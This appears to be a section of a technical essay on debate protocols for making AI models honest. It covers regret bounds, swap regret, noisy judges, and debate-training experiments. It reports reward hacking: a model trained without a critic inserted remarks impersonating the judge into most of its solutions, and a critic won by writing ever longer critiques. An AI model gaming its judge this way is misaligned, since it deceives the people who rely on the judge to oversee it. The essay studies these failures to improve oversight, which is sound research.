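### Algorithms for very large games

Exponential weights can't keep a score for each of $2^{1000}$ strategies, so Chen and colleagues assume an *oracle*, a procedure that takes the opponent's past play and returns the best response to it in one step. Training a model to convergence against stored copies of its opponent would be a rough practical equivalent.

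Always playing the best response doesn't guarantee low regret, because best responses are predictable. In the conference programme example, if Bob always prepares for the day on which Alice has most often put the clash, he will be wrong whenever she anticipates this and picks another day. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result that no efficient algorithm with only this kind of oracle has low regret in every game. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader makes the choices less predictable by adding random noise to each strategy's past total before picking the best. It calls the oracle once per round and achieves the rate of $\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$.

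Chen and colleagues also tested the idea in debates between copies of GPT-3.5, using 100 reading questions with the source passages hidden from the judge. They added noise to the judge's feedback and made the debaters sample their words more randomly. With both changes, the judge picked the correct answer more often than in the control condition ($p=0.045$). The experiment involved no training and did not measure regret, so it is only weak evidence about either.

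Ordinary low regret doesn't rule out the coordinated lies in the game with two formats, but low *swap regret*, a stronger condition, does. A player has low swap regret if it could not have gained much by following any rule of the form "whenever I played this, I should have played that". If all players have low swap regret, their play leads to a correlated equilibrium, but low swap regret is usually harder to achieve as $N$ grows.

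*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) gives an algorithm whose swap regret bound does not depend on $N$ when there is a small, unknown set of $r$ strategies that earn at least 1 whatever the opponent does, while all others earn at most some constant below 1. The algorithm starts with a short list of strategies and repeatedly adds best responses. The list stays short because a best response always belongs to the hidden set, as anything outside would earn less. Average swap regret then falls as $\sqrt{r^3(\ln r)/T}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a swap regret of 1% takes about 23 million rounds when $r=10$ and 46 billion when $r=100$.

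Buzaglo and colleagues give all grammatical sentences as an example of the hidden set. Such a set makes learning faster, but it also includes persuasive lies, which the algorithm finds as quickly as the truth. If the set contained only honest strategies, each would beat every lie by at least $1-\rho$, and ordinary low regret would be enough to rule out frequent lying.

### Hard questions remain hard

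Roughgarden's *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* (2014) shows that computational hardness limits how good equilibria can be. If every equilibrium of a game gives a nearly optimal solution to some problem, and an efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium, then that algorithm also finds a nearly optimal solution efficiently. When finding such a solution is known or believed to be hard, one of the two assumptions has to be false.

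The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose the questions ask for digits of the prime factors of huge numbers, and a protocol guarantees 99% correct answers in every $\varepsilon$-CCE. If ordinary training could reliably bring regret below $\varepsilon$ in a reasonable time, developers could factor these numbers by running the training and reading off the answers, but nobody knows how to factor them efficiently on an ordinary computer. So either regret would stay high for an infeasibly long time, or no network of that size could play the honest strategy, and the guarantee would not apply.

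An honesty bound is therefore useful for questions that models can learn to answer but might have an incentive to answer falsely, but it does not help with questions they could not have learned to answer.

### Learning what the judge accepts

Debaters don't start out knowing which arguments will persuade the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies how many mistakes they make while they find out. Its basic inequality has a short proof. Call a round *irrefutable* if Alice's answer and arguments would have won against any Bob. In such a round her answer must be correct, so if $U$ of the $T$ rounds are irrefutable, she makes at most $T-U$ mistakes. One debater loses each round, so $T$ is the sum of Alice's losses $L_A$ and Bob's losses $L_B$. The number of mistakes, $M$, therefore satisfies

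$$M\;\le\;T-U\;=\;L_A+(L_B-U). \qquad (33)$$

$L_A$ is Alice's regret compared with a perfect Alice, who never loses. $L_B-U$ is Bob's regret compared with a perfect critic, who loses only the irrefutable rounds.

Bob's losses alone would be a poor target, as the earlier example of a Bob who always agrees with Alice showed. If Bob instead minimises regret in that example, he always argues for the opposite answer, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average over the entire run.

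It also isn't enough for debaters to have the lowest regret that anyone could guarantee, because that may still be high. In another example, Alice has to guess which of two arguments will hold up on almost every possible question, so she can't guarantee fewer than $T/2$ losses. The one exception is an easy question on which the judge's verdict reveals the true answer. If Alice keeps guessing at random on this question, she still meets the $T/2$ standard. If no other question comes up, she is wrong half of the time, while debaters who cooperated to find the truth would make at most one mistake.

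The paper's most worrying result concerns a judge who occasionally errs. Suppose that 400 arguments are available and the true answer is either "no" or "yes". If it is "yes", exactly one argument proves it, and the judge says "yes" only when a debater uses that argument. The debaters can test two arguments per round. With a perfect judge, they finish in 200 rounds, and if they alternate between the two answers while testing, they make 100 mistakes. Now suppose the judge may wrongly say "no" up to ten times. One failure no longer rules out an argument, so the debaters have to test each one more than ten times. Over 4,000 rounds, any learning method makes at least about 1,000 mistakes on average, although the judge errs in at most 0.25% of rounds.

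In general, if the best deterministic learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ misjudged rounds can raise that number to the order of $dk$. The paper gives a method that makes at most $16dk$ mistakes on average. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers except for $k$ false ones, the error rate eventually falls to the rate of false answers. The paper proves these results for debaters who cooperate, but the lower bound holds for every way of choosing answers and arguments, so it also applies to opposed debaters.

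This adds a difficulty that doesn't appear in (18). Ten misjudged rounds in 4,000 would lower completeness by only 0.25 percentage points, and the bound by about the same amount. By (33), the other mistakes must appear as regret. So even a judge who is almost always right can make low regret very slow to reach.

### Regret in small repeated games

Researchers have measured the regret of language models, but mainly in small games that the models play without further training. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models choose repeatedly among a fixed set of actions. After each round, the models learned the loss that every action would have produced. Average regret shrank as play continued in most settings, including many repeated games between models, but GPT-4's did not shrink in some simple cases. The researchers then designed a training objective that penalises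 regret directly, which helped in those cases.

Park and colleagues say they are not trying to settle whether language models are low-regret learners. Their games also lack two features that make debate difficult: a debater has an enormous number of possible responses, and it never sees what the responses it didn't give would have earned. The models in these games adapted by reading the record of past rounds, whereas training changes a model's weights.

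### Training prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. In each iteration, they ran three debates per question and updated the estimator so that its probabilities would better match the verdicts of GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 on the subclaims. They updated the prover only every five iterations, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

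The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative for the smallest model and close to zero for the larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations and did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

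Guan and Hou's measurements suggest that the prover hardly learned. Its distance from the original model stayed almost flat throughout, and they note that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way. This is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that the agents settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information.

This doesn't look like a dishonest equilibrium with low regret. An estimator that stays near 50% is badly wrong about every subclaim that is clearly true or false, so a prover that could tell the true ones from the false ones should have found easy rewards. If a model of this size could tell them apart, the prover's regret was high. If it couldn't, the honest strategy was unavailable and the theorems give no guarantee. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases. It also changed the game by rewarding the estimator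 for accuracy instead of for lowering the prover's payoff. The results suggest that the protocol is hard to train, but they don't test its equilibria.

### Training ordinary debate

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The same network plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A weaker frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice earns the share $r$ of eight verdicts that favour her, and Bob earns $1-r$. This setup is close to the fixed-judge game behind (18).

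Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was similar, at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% from training directly on the correct answers.

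We can use Equation (31) to interpret these numbers. The policy trained on correct answers suggests that a network like this can solve at least 77.3% of the problems, so most of debate's 25% error rate may reflect limited ability. If that policy convinced the judge whenever it was right, and an honest Bob exposed every wrong answer, the remaining 2.6-point gap would mean that the two regrets total at least 2.6%. With a less reliable judge, some of the gap could arise even without regret.

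The judge seems to have been an obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained a separate Bob with access to the correct answers. When they rewarded him for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. So even a Bob who knows that an answer is wrong may often fail to win, which would make $s$ high and the bound weak.

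Bob can also defeat a correct Alice. In early experiments with no limit on the length of his critiques, he wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate. Regret can be low in such a run because an honest Alice would lose as well, but completeness fails. Limits of up to 150 words on Bob's critiques prevented this, though they left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also discuss concurrent work with an easier maths dataset, in which answers became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

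In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before. This is some evidence that training can move a model away from a dishonest starting point when the payoffs favour correct answers. But, as they acknowledge, a model prompted to answer wrongly is much easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

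Earlier experiments provide less evidence about honesty. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters made a judge's verdicts more accurate. But the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the results don't show whether a debater would have chosen to defend the correct answer.

It is less clear how much Bob has to learn. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On a set of programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques barely improved accuracy further. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, debating a frozen critic was no better than having no critic.

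The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment chose among at most 20 solutions at a time, while a full training run lets Alice search for errors that a frozen Bob never catches. His regret would rise as she found them, and (18) would correctly give a weaker guarantee.

### Measuring regret in a run

The win rate during training is a poor guide to regret because both debaters change at once. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during training and had each Alice debate Bobs from slightly earlier and later. Later Alices did better against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through the run, and later Bobs did better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that there was no consistent trend or clear cycling.

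A full table of such matches would give a lower limit on regret. Here is a made-up example with three saved copies of each debater, where each entry is Alice's chance of winning:

| | Early Bob | Middle Bob | Late Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early Alice** | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Middle Alice** | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **Late Alice** | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In the actual run, each Alice played the Bob from the same stage of training, so her win rate hardly changed and averaged 60.7%. The late Alice would have won 69.3% of the time against the same three Bobs, so Alice's regret is at least 8.7%. The late Bob would have limited the three Alices to an average win rate of 52.7%, so Bob's regret is at least 8%. Most of this regret comes from the early rounds, when both were still learning. Since the bound holds for any set of rounds, developers can leave out the early ones and measure regret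 only after progress has levelled off.

The matches have to be real debates. Rescoring old transcripts with a new solution from Alice wouldn't work, because Bob would have written a different critique.

Saved copies can show that regret is high but not that it is low, because the run may never have produced a better strategy. But for the certificate, developers only have to test the honest policies. On problems with known answers, they can train an approximately honest Alice on the answers and add it to the table as another row. Arcadia Alignment's method might offer a way to do this one question at a time. It generates 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 replies to each critique, and scores every combination. On questions with known answers, the scores show how much Alice would gain by switching to one of the correct solutions. Generating the arguments cost about $500 per question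 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the method can't find arguments that the model would almost never produce.

In auctions, an analyst with a record of all the bids can calculate what any other fixed bid would have earned, but only by assuming how much the bidder valued the item. Each possible value implies a different level of regret, and with enough data the analyst can rule out values that would make the bidder implausibly careless. The remaining regrets can then go into a welfare bound such as (5). Developers of a debate protocol don't have to infer the rewards, because they set them. But they can't try every debating policy the way an analyst can try every bid, which is just a number.

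### From the average to the last checkpoint

Low regret limits dishonesty only on average over a run. If Alice is honest for 99,000 rounds and lies in the last 1,000, her average honesty is 99%, but the final model always lies. An average of 99% means that at most 10% of the saved copies can lie on more than 10% of questions, but it doesn't show which ones.

Developers could deploy a copy chosen at random from the measured part of the run, whose expected honesty equals the average over that part. Continuing to train during deployment, as Buhl and colleagues plan, also helps because the average then covers the deployed models. Choosing the best copy is harder. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without Bob, accuracy peaked and then fell while rewards kept rising, so finding the peak required the correct answers. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak, so the choice of copy mattered less.

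The certificate can also apply to the final model directly. Inequality (12) holds at every outcome, whether or not it is an equilibrium. If the last versions of the debaters are $a_T$ and $b_T$, then

$$H(a_T)\;\ge\;\theta-\sum_{i,a}y_{i,a}\,g_{i,a}(a_T,b_T). \qquad (34)$$

Developers then need to know only how much each final model would gain by switching to honesty, and the history of the run no longer matters. In debate with a fixed judge, the test is simpler still. Against an honest Bob, wrong answers win with probability at most $s$, so

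$$H(a_T)\;\ge\;\frac{u(a_T,\hat b)-s}{1-s}. \qquad (35)$$

Alice's regret and the trained Bob have both dropped out. Developers just run the final Alice against an honest Bob and count her wins.

The difficulty is finding an honest Bob. For most protocols, he would have to be a model that reliably exposes errors, and a developer with such a model would already have solved much of the oversight problem. But in the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, an ordinary program can often play honest Bob. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, each wrong answer loses at least one in 64 debates on average. If the final Alice loses 0.05% of debates against the program, and the human judge makes no mistakes, she is wrong on at most 3.2% of questions. A million debates would estimate this limit with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, but a human would have to judge each one.
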